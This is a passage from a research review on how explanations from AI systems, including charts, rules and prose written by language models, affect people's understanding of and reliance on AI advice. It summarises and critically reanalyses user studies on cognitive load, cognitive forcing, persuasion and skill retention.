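The main experiment used a COGAM version for Boston house prices that combined high accuracy with low cognitive load. Each of 398 people studied this version, a linear model or the full curves. People read the COGAM charts faster than the full curves (p = 0.0043) and reproduced them better from memory. On both measures, they did about as well with the COGAM charts as with the linear ones.

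The ranking changed when people could see the charts again and had to work out how a change in one feature would affect the price. They were most accurate with the full curves, less accurate with COGAM and least accurate with the linear model (p < 0.0001). People can read the answer off a curve, but they have to multiply to get it from a lollipop chart, and counting chunks doesn't measure that work. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The simpler charts helped people who had to remember the explanation, but most users of an AI system can look at the explanation while they decide.

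Self-rated effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ between the groups, perhaps because everyone found memorising charts demanding. Only about a fifth of the people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test, so the results may not apply to ordinary users. Simplifying the charts also changed the predictions, so the three groups learned about different models. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an easier display from that of a simpler model.

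### Teaching a rule and then the exceptions

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) kept the AI the same and changed only its explanation. The AI predicted house prices near Seattle with a model too complex to display, and each explanation approximated it with a few factors. For example, living area might add $95,000 per thousand square feet in a typical house. For houses of at least 2,500 square feet, the explanation shows the same rate plus an extra $120,000 per thousand square feet. Users learn one general rule and then only how special cases differ from it.

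The software chooses the factors by minimising

squared gaps between explanation and AI + λ × total size of the differences

A larger λ pushes more of the differences to zero. This leaves users less to remember but makes the explanation less faithful, meaning that it follows the AI less closely. The table gives the average gap between the price each explanation implies and the price the AI predicts.

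| Explanation | All houses | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for every house | $68,400 | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Two separate rules | $48,500 | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| One rule plus differences | $53,800 | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| A new rule for each house | $32,400 | $26,900 | $47,000 |

In the user study, 160 people each saw one type of explanation for 30 houses. For each house, they estimated the price the AI would predict without seeing the explanation, estimated it again with the explanation, and then saw the AI's actual prediction.

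People who had learned one rule, with or without differences, took an average of 46.8 seconds to make the estimate without the explanation, compared with 55.7 seconds for the other two groups. Bo and colleagues conclude that the incremental format, one rule plus differences, was as quick as a single rule and as good for understanding as two separate rules. But they tested the time difference only between the two pairs of groups, so it is less certain that showing differences is quicker than showing two separate rules.

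The evidence that the incremental format is easier to remember is weak. People recalled most factors about equally well whichever explanation they had seen. The exception was the fixed adjustment in each price calculation. People with the incremental explanation recalled it better than people with a single rule or a new rule for each house, but not significantly better than people with two separate rules.

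The study measured how well people predicted the AI's behavior, not whether they made better decisions or caught its mistakes. It also had no group that received the AI's advice without an explanation.

### Simplifying too far

Simplifying an explanation can leave people worse at estimating an AI's output, and a designer who measures only time and satisfaction would miss this. The single rule was among the quickest explanations to use, and people rated it about as helpful as the others. But with the explanation visible, their estimates of the AI's price were off by an average of $145,100, compared with $66,000 for the other groups. Without it, the errors were $270,100 for the single-rule group and $172,600 for the others.

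People with the single rule did worse than if they had simply copied the price it implied. Based on the faithfulness figures, copying would have given an average error of around $81,000 on an even mix of smaller and larger houses. People may have noticed that the rule was often wrong and guessed at corrections.

A rule that is wrong for a minority of cases can also hide a fault in the AI. Suppose the AI adds $17,000 to its price estimate for each bathroom in most houses, but far too much in large ones. A single rule giving an average amount would look reasonable for all houses, so users would have no reason to question the AI's estimates for large ones.

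Designers should check an explanation's faithfulness before testing it on people. They should also measure faithfulness separately for unusual cases and for cases where the AI is wrong, because typical cases dominate the overall average, and decide beforehand how much unfaithfulness they will accept. Removing repeated labels or putting related numbers side by side doesn't affect faithfulness, so it makes sense to try such changes before removing content.

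### Making people think before they accept advice

Explanations don't help if people don't look at them. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before they accept its advice. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it with an AI that suggested healthier meals. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. In some designs, they had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. In the three forms being tested, they either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it. Each of the 199 people in the analysis used two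 designs from a larger set. The AI was wrong on three of the 12 meals that counted in each round, because it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explained advice immediately | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance | | 64% | 48% |

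Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), and its three forms did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people given cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the figures in the table, they picked the right ingredient in about 72% of those cases when the advice appeared immediately and 67% with forcing. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. Forcing is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

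People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task more difficult. Average trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, though not significantly. The paper also concludes that people liked the most effective designs least. That conclusion rests largely on correlations between ratings and performance, which don't show that an effective design has to be unpopular, because people who trust an AI more may accept more of its mistakes whatever the design.

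It is also unclear who benefits most. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people with high need for cognition, and from 50% to 37% among the rest. Only the larger drop was significant, but the paper reports no direct test of the difference between the groups. When the AI was wrong, both groups also became better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The groups differed more on the complete decision, which included the replacement, because only people with high need for cognition improved significantly. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate advice.

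Everyone who received advice in this experiment also received an explanation. Forcing may have led people to read the explanation more carefully, or it may just have given them time to study the photograph. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) also objects that forcing designs still explain only the AI's own recommendation, so someone who begins to doubt it gets no help in comparing the alternatives.

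Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forms of forcing did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition.

### Partial explanations and questions about the AI's plan

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and another 210 correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

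In both experiments, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because users who have to fill in the missing part need more effort to check the answer. If a full explanation makes the answer easy to check, there is little reason to withhold part of it. Partial explanations might still suit training, where working out the rest is part of the exercise, but these experiments did not test that.

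In a later paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) adds that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing people to think can only make them use knowledge they already have. He also points out that an expert who already examines advice critically may find waiting for it tedious.

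Forcing may also be useful for longer work by AI systems, which often list their planned steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with mistakes planted in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

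Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups (H = 2.99, p = 0.39), though the exercises could have increased workload modestly without the test detecting it. When people rated the exercises themselves, they found identifying assumptions less mentally demanding than doing both exercises.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing load. Overreliance was lower in that group than in the what-if group (p = 0.008 after correction), but not significantly lower than in the control group, which is the comparison that would show whether the exercise helped. The control group had also done some checking, because all participants had already rated how ready the plan and draft were.

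In the raw figures, people judged the AI's work most accurately with the assumptions exercise and less accurately when a plan contained a mistake. Both patterns reverse in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, people with the assumptions exercise had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly, possibly because the analysis was mistakenly set up to predict wrong judgements instead of right ones. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the exercises.

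### Choosing which strategy to try

The right way to present explanations depends on whether users are overwhelmed or uninterested. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger note that there is no simple method for measuring how much thought people give to decisions they make with a machine's help, and they propose developing a questionnaire.

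Researchers can ask a few users to work through a case with the explanation and say what it implies about the AI's answer. If users can do this when asked but don't when working alone, the problem is probably a lack of engagement. If they try and fail, the explanation may be too demanding, or they may lack the knowledge to use it. Giving them the same information in an easier layout can help researchers distinguish between these two causes.

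| What users do | What to try |
|---|---|
| Study the explanation but lose track or run out of time | Fewer charts, less searching between text and image, or a general rule followed by exceptions |
| Understand the explanation when asked, but accept advice without reading it | Answering first, waiting or asking for advice, mainly in cases where mistakes are likely |
| Read the explanation only when checking is easy | A layout that lowers the verification cost, before any forcing |
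| Fail to understand it even with time and a simple layout | Training or a different kind of explanation |

Some users will need both simpler explanations and forcing. A doctor may ignore a long explanation because earlier ones took too much effort, and a 30-second wait would not make it easier to follow. The designer could simplify the explanation first and add forcing only if the doctor still doesn't read it.

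### Testing a redesign fairly

A test of an easier layout, like a test for overload, should keep the AI, its advice and the information the same. It should also give both groups equally difficult cases and the same time limit, practice and pay. Bo and colleagues came close when they compared two separate rules with one rule plus differences, but the factors also changed slightly. They could have isolated the effect of the format by showing the second of the two separate rules as differences from the first, so that both formats implied exactly the same prices.

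If a redesign has to remove information, researchers should report how much less faithful the explanation became. They should also test the redesign on cases they did not use while designing it. Otherwise, they may choose a layout that happens to suit a few familiar examples.

Forcing needs a different comparison, because answering first or waiting can help people even without an explanation. A full test has four groups. In these invented results, the figures show overreliance:

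| | Advice appears immediately | People answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 60% | 45% |
| Explained advice | 58% | 35% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces overreliance by 15 percentage points without an explanation. The explanation reduces it by two points when advice appears immediately and by ten when people answer first. With an explanation, answering first therefore reduces overreliance by 23 points, but 15 of those would have occurred without one. Researchers who tested only the bottom row, where everyone receives an explanation, would see only the 23-point fall and might conclude that forcing people to answer first had made them use the explanation.

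Both kinds of test should include a group that sees the old explanation and a group that sees only the AI's advice, because a redesigned explanation can be much better than a bad one and still help users no more than the advice alone.

### From a pattern of results to the next test

To diagnose an explanation, researchers can compare advice with the explanation to advice alone on the same cases, look at right and wrong advice separately, and match the results to the closest pattern below. The cause listed for each pattern is only a first guess, so they should run the suggested test before redesigning the explanation.

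| Accuracy | Effort | Time | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same or lower | Same or shorter | The explanation makes checking easier | Repeat with new cases and everyday users |
| Higher | Higher | Longer | The explanation is useful but demanding | Give the same information in an easier layout |
| Same or lower | Higher | Longer | The explanation overloads people or contains nothing useful | Try an easier layout; if that fails, estimate what an ideal user could gain |
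| Same | Same | Same | People ignore the explanation or can already check the answer without it | Ask about its content; if they haven't read it, test forcing with and without the explanation |
| Same | Lower | Shorter | Checking is easier, or people catch fewer mistakes but accept more right advice | Compare overreliance and underreliance |
| Lower when the AI is wrong | Lower | Shorter | The explanation persuades people to stop checking | Have people answer first, with and without the explanation |
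| Lower in unusual cases | Same or lower | Same or shorter | The explanation is too simple to describe the AI | Measure faithfulness in those cases and restore the missing detail |

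## Testing explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations tested so far were charts, heatmaps or short rules, and researchers decided their content in advance. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate explanations in fluent prose, usually whether or not the user wants them. Prose explanations are easy to read, but it is harder to test whether they help.

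### What changes when the explanation is prose

An explanation written by a language model may give reasons to believe an answer without describing how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) created explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer to a question was correct. They did this for both the right answer and the wrong one, and ChatGPT argued for each.

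Some models also generate a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed some participants the trace that a model had generated while solving an exam problem. Others saw a justification written afterwards by a different model, which had not solved the problem. Participants said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace.

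The explanations also vary in length. ChatGPT's answers to Kim's questions ranged from 48 to 213 words until the researchers limited them to 180. A longer explanation may be more convincing just because it looks thorough.

Users can also ask follow-up questions, but an explanation may make them less likely to do so. When Kim's participants saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, they wrote a follow-up question in 65.3% of cases, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. It is less clear that asking would have helped. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT and then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

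| Feature of prose | Measure it affects | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| May not describe how the AI reached its answer | Mental model and simulation tests | Mark users against what the AI does in new cases, not against the explanation |
| Can persuade without informing | Satisfaction, trust and overall accuracy | Report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately |
| Varies in length | Time per case | Record the word count, and start timing when the first word appears |
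| Invites further questions | Decisions after a single reply | Count follow-up questions, and compare answers before and after them |

### Explanations and sources for factual questions

In Kim's main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta answered four of the eight correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

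| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.002). Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations also increased overreliance, but judging from the published figures, the 4.6-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The evidence that sources help is stronger, because they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points while raising acceptance of right ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002).

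Every participant saw every kind of reply, which may have exaggerated the effects, because people who saw only answers without explanations or sources would have had less reason to find them suspicious. In their comments, 28 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 said they had done so when it gave no sources.

People clicked on source links in only 22% to 28% of the cases that had them, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, which users of a real chatbot can't assume.

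Contradictions within an explanation seemed to help people notice mistakes. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million, which is about half the 430 million it gave for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). But only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, and their wrong answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

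### Who uses the explanation and who uses the evidence

People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* put two evidence documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The control group's "explanation" was a single sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty.

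In the control group, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with real explanations, but overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.307). It was 35.5% in the control group, 39.5% with explanations of the verdict and 32.1% with explanations of the AI's uncertainty. Explanations may have replaced some of the reading without doing harm, but with about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

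The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment and looks more closely at "subjective reliance" (called trust in the original paper), the willingness to rely on the AI that participants reported afterwards. People with higher scores said they had used the explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the evidence less often (r = −0.29). These correlations account for only 7% and 8% of the variation, respectively. They don't show whether distrust led people to check the evidence or whether finding mistakes in it made them less willing to rely on the AI.

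Another result casts doubt on these figures. Across all participants, those with higher scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the thesis reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Combining groups can reverse a correlation if their averages are far apart, but here the average reliance scores were between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. Some of these correlations must be wrong, possibly because of a reversed sign.

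### Persuasion without information

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Each person made 20 predictions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of the people saw only the AI's predictions. The others also saw explanations that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

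Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03), but neither persuasive style had a significant effect. Reliance tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness.

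In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This would explain why accuracy stayed the same, but the experiment could also have missed a small improvement. With 80 people per group making 20 decisions each, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is at least three percentage points.

Response times were longer with explanations, mainly because of the extremely persuasive ones. The published times probably understate how much time all three styles of explanation added. The explanations appeared word by word, at an average of about 16 words per second, and timing started only when the last word appeared, so it missed any reading people did before then.

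Palod and colleagues studied persuasion when people had little other evidence for judging an AI's answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. The AI's answer was wrong on half of the problems, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
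|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Showing arguments for and against the answer is promising, since it was the only format that clearly moved both figures in the right direction without favouring one side. But with 25 people per group, each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so the fall in overreliance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

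Whether the justifications helped in this study depends on the measure. The main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw the answer alone and 43.9% when they also saw a justification. But people who saw justifications accepted more wrong answers, and false trust fell only because the number of right answers they accepted rose even more.

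Ratings of helpfulness were also a poor guide to whether a reasoning trace helped people judge answers correctly. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Experiments in which prose seemed to help

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a more encouraging result. Its 240 participants, who had all bought or evaluated used cars before, judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, was right about 75% of them. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, without significantly reducing how often people caught the AI's mistakes. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall verdict and 3.8 points when they also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs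 and the specifications.

Without explanations, people answered correctly about 62% of the time, so just following the AI more often was likely to raise their scores. The lack of a significant drop in the share of the AI's mistakes that people overruled is also weak reassurance, because the confidence interval allows for explanations having changed that share from 40% to anything between about 32% and 44%.

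Although this experiment looks like good news and Kim's looks like a warning, people responded to the explanations in much the same way:

| Task | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | AI's accuracy in the test | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, no sources | +11.0 points | +4.6 points | 50% | +3.2 points |
| Exam problems, justification | +13.6 | +3.8 | 50% | +4.5 |
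| Used cars | +4.7 | +2.3 | 75% | +2.9 |
| Fact-checking, verdict explained | +3.3 | +4.0 | 50% | −0.4 |

In the first three rows, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, with a larger rise for right answers. Explanations may have helped them slightly in telling the two apart, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. In the used-car experiment, the effect on accepting advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts (p = 0.387), and the researchers warn against reading the result as better detection of mistakes.

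Part of the apparent difference between the results comes from the AI's accuracy. If Kim's participants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 75% of the time, explanations would have raised their accuracy by about seven points instead of three. The tasks also differed. Car buyers could compare an explanation with the listing's photographs and specifications, and had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. Kim's participants had to trust Theta's facts unless they opened a source. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone had evidence available, so the explanations may have had little to add. Marusich's participants were told the right answer each time, so they could learn how much to trust the AI without any explanation.

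The used-car experiment also found that several explanations or verdicts from one AI can look like independent confirmation. When the AI's verdict from the photographs matched its verdict from the specifications, showing people both reduced the share of the AI's mistakes they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the listings so that agreement did not make a verdict more likely to be correct.

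*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much larger benefit, using logic questions from the US law school admission test. People answered 72.5% of questions correctly with an LLM's explanations and 48.5% with only the AI's prediction. The AI was right 60% of the time. People with explanations answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, the highest rate of any group.

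A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find where it fails. This fits the theory that explanations help when they let users verify an answer. But explanations by experts raised accuracy on the same questions to only 55.5%, so being able to check the argument can't fully explain the benefit. Judging from the test statistics, the experiment had only about 80 participants in four groups, and it needs repeating with more.

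### Signs of difficulty in real conversations

Experiments use short, fixed replies, but people often talk to a chatbot for much longer. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had agreed to share. They couldn't measure mental effort directly, so they looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating an earlier request, and users saying they didn't understand the reply.

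Software detected repetition by comparing the words in each request with those in earlier ones. It can wrongly count a request as a repetition when the user is just moving on to a detail, such as when someone asks about index funds and bond funds for a pension and then types "index funds". The method also misses people who give up silently or misunderstand a reply without noticing.

Users repeated themselves less often, on average, after longer replies, so length was not a consistent sign of difficulty. Among short replies, those with more varied vocabulary were followed by less repetition from users, but this difference shrank as replies grew longer. In conversations about money, users asked for clarification less often after longer replies if those replies had few content words relative to words such as "the" and "of", and more often if they had many. After adjustment for other features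 of the conversation, users trying to learn about finance had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification, while those looking up a simple fact had about 0.75 times the odds.

Wang and colleagues suggest that replies have a "complexity budget", so that users can cope with a reply that is long or dense but struggle with one that is both. This resembles cognitive load theory, but the logs can't show that the combination caused the difficulty. A complicated question may lead to a long, dense reply, and its answer may be hard to understand however the AI writes it. The analysis adjusts for the topic and the user's aim, but not for how much the user already knew. Nor does it adjust for the number of requests in a conversation, even though longer conversations have more opportunities for repetition.

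The comparison between chatbots has the same weakness. Gemini users had about four times the odds of repeating themselves, but people chose their own chatbot and may have used the two for different purposes. To find out whether one style of reply is harder to follow than another, researchers would have to randomly assign styles for the same questions and measure understanding directly.

### Controls suited to prose

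Even with random assignment, researchers cannot tell which difference caused an effect if the versions of the text differ in several ways at once. A test of prose therefore needs comparison texts that vary the content of an explanation separately from its length and fluency.

| Version | What it contains | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The AI's answer | Whether the explanation changes anything |
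| Fluent but uninformative | The answer restated at the same length as the real explanation | Whether length and fluency are enough to persuade people |
| Real explanation | Reasons for the answer | Whether the reasons add anything to length and fluency |
| Flawed explanation | The same text with a mistake planted in it | Whether people examine the reasons |

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers without an explanation, 58% with the uninformative text and 59% with the real explanation. Nearly all of the harm would then come from the mere presence of fluent text. The uninformative text serves the same purpose as a placebic explanation. It has to be as long as the real explanation, unlike the one-sentence control in the fact-checking experiment.

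Researchers can match the length of explanations by setting a word limit and then checking the average length of each version. Marusich and colleagues checked their versions and found only small differences in word count and reading level. The extremely persuasive version still contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so matching length does not isolate persuasiveness. To test the effect of length itself, researchers should keep the content the same and expand only the wording. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues, 2026) varied both length and correctness, and found that length alone did not reliably improve people's accuracy, while the correctness of the explanation mattered much more.

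Researchers should pair **deliberately wrong explanations** with some right answers as well as wrong ones. If people accept a right answer equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, they are probably not examining the reasoning. For wrong answers, researchers can compare a consistent argument with one that contradicts itself, using the same questions for both. This would show whether the contradictions in Kim's experiment helped or whether those questions were easier. Researchers should tell participants afterwards which information was false.

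Researchers should give sources to some of the people in every group, including the group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. Otherwise they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the evidence. They should record whether people open the sources, and include some sources that don't support the answer. The task must also give people a reason to use the AI. In early trials of the fact-checking experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide whether claims were true, and many read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked people whether they would use the AI's verdict.

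## Measuring again as users and systems change

Most experiments on explanations last a single session, but people may use the finished product for years. Turek's summary of DARPA's programme warns that "measures can change over time" without specifying what changes. A person's score might change, for instance because practice makes the explanation quicker to read. The score might stay the same but mean something different, for instance because people have started using the rating scale in a new way. Or researchers might need a different measure because their priorities have changed after six months of use.

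### What experience does to the benefit

Practice makes people faster at the task and at reading the explanation. But explanations can also become less useful as the novelty wears off, if people study them closely for a few days and then stop looking at them. A study that measures only the first session will miss both changes.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, cite two studies in which a good first impression of an AI was crucial for people to develop trust in it. In one of them, people who knew the subject well could adjust their trust as they saw more of the AI's performance. If an AI makes several mistakes in the first few cases of a test, the results may reflect the damaged first impression more than the explanation. Randomising the order of the cases for each person prevents this from affecting one group more than another.

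Experience can turn a helpful explanation into a burden. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed teaching experiments in which methods that worked very well for beginners stopped helping more experienced learners or made them do worse. According to cognitive load theory, a worked solution gives beginners steps they don't know, but people who already know the steps still have to read the solution and reconcile it with their own method, which is extraneous load. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 people, supports the effect.

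"Expertise" here means knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out. A radiologist with 24 years in the field may be a beginner at reading heatmaps, while a trainee who has used them for a month may already find them redundant.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) found a similar pattern among people working with a collaborative robot. Explanations of the robot's behaviour improved novices' performance, though more complex explanations could overload them. Experts performed worse when given explanations (p < 0.05 for all three results). The researchers think experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from understanding the robot better.

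A smaller study of 38 people, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), is less informative. People with explanations averaged 114.2 points, and people without them averaged 125.0. The paper gives a p-value of 0.087 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply one of about 0.14. People who heard spoken explanations improved fastest. The researchers describe this difference as systematic, but it too could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

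To learn whether an explanation starts to hinder novices as they gain experience, researchers would have to follow beginners over time, giving some the AI's advice with explanations and others the advice alone. Comparing novices with experts isn't enough, because the two groups differ in other ways. There is also little evidence on experienced users, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. In the meantime, designers can let users hide the parts of an explanation they already know. With the incremental format of Bo and colleagues, for example, experienced users could hide the general rule and see only the exceptions.

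### When the same rating means something else

Zhang and colleagues abandoned difficulty ratings for their biographies because the ratings could drift during a session. They give the example of someone who rates the first three decisions 1 out of 5, the lowest difficulty. After three more decisions, this person realises that some are even easier, and would now rate the earlier ones 2. The rating would change because the person's idea of "easy" has changed, even though the early decisions are no more difficult than before.

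Ratings of mental effort could drift in the same way over weeks. Suppose a radiologist rates the effort of using a heatmap at 6 out of 9 in week 1 and at 4 in week 8. The heatmap may have become easier to use, or the radiologist may have seen some very demanding cases and now reserve 6 for those.

Testing a second group, which gets advice without explanations, at the same times solves part of the problem. If both groups' ratings drift equally, the difference between them is unaffected. The comparison fails if the explanation changes people's standards, for example by making them aware of how much they don't know. Researchers can then ask people which of two cases took more effort, which doesn't require them to place either case on a scale. They can also measure effort without ratings, for example by timing how quickly people react to a vibration.

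The same recorded behaviour can also mean something different over time. In the first week, someone may open every explanation out of curiosity, but after two months they may open one only when they doubt the answer. Fewer clicks would then indicate more selective use, not necessarily neglect. Researchers can check this by comparing how often people open explanations when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

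### What people can do without the AI

On the first day, it makes sense to measure whether users understand an explanation. After months of use, it may matter more whether they have learned something from it or lost skills they used to have. Lost skills matter because users may have to do the task themselves during an outage, and because people who can no longer do the task will find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes.

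Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people learn from different kinds of help. Across three experiments, 740 people saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each experiment covered eight facts, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, with three questions on each. Participants answered the first question without help, the second under one of three conditions, and the third without help.

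Each experiment had three conditions, two of which were the same every time. In one, participants got no help from the AI and learned only whether their answer was right. In another, they also read an explanation after answering. In the third, a simulated AI offered help that differed between experiments. The AI was always right, though participants were told it might not be.

The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

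gain = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. (If the score falls, the formula divides by the first score instead.)

| Help from the AI | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards, without help | Gain afterwards for people told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after people had answered | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
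| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions while people had them, so measuring only those decisions would have made all three look successful. But only one kind, in which the AI gave an explanation and left the decision to people, taught them significantly more than being told just "right" or "wrong" (p = 0.0007). A replication had the same result. Reading an explanation after answering, without any AI, taught people about as much (gains of 0.320 to 0.354) but didn't help them with the question they had just answered.

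Gajos and Mamykina think that people who see a recommendation can skip the explanation, but people told only that avocados are fatty have to work out which meal to choose. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not produce learning either, although it can reduce overreliance. The researchers suggest that answering first may lead people to reflect on what they already know instead of combining it with the AI's information.

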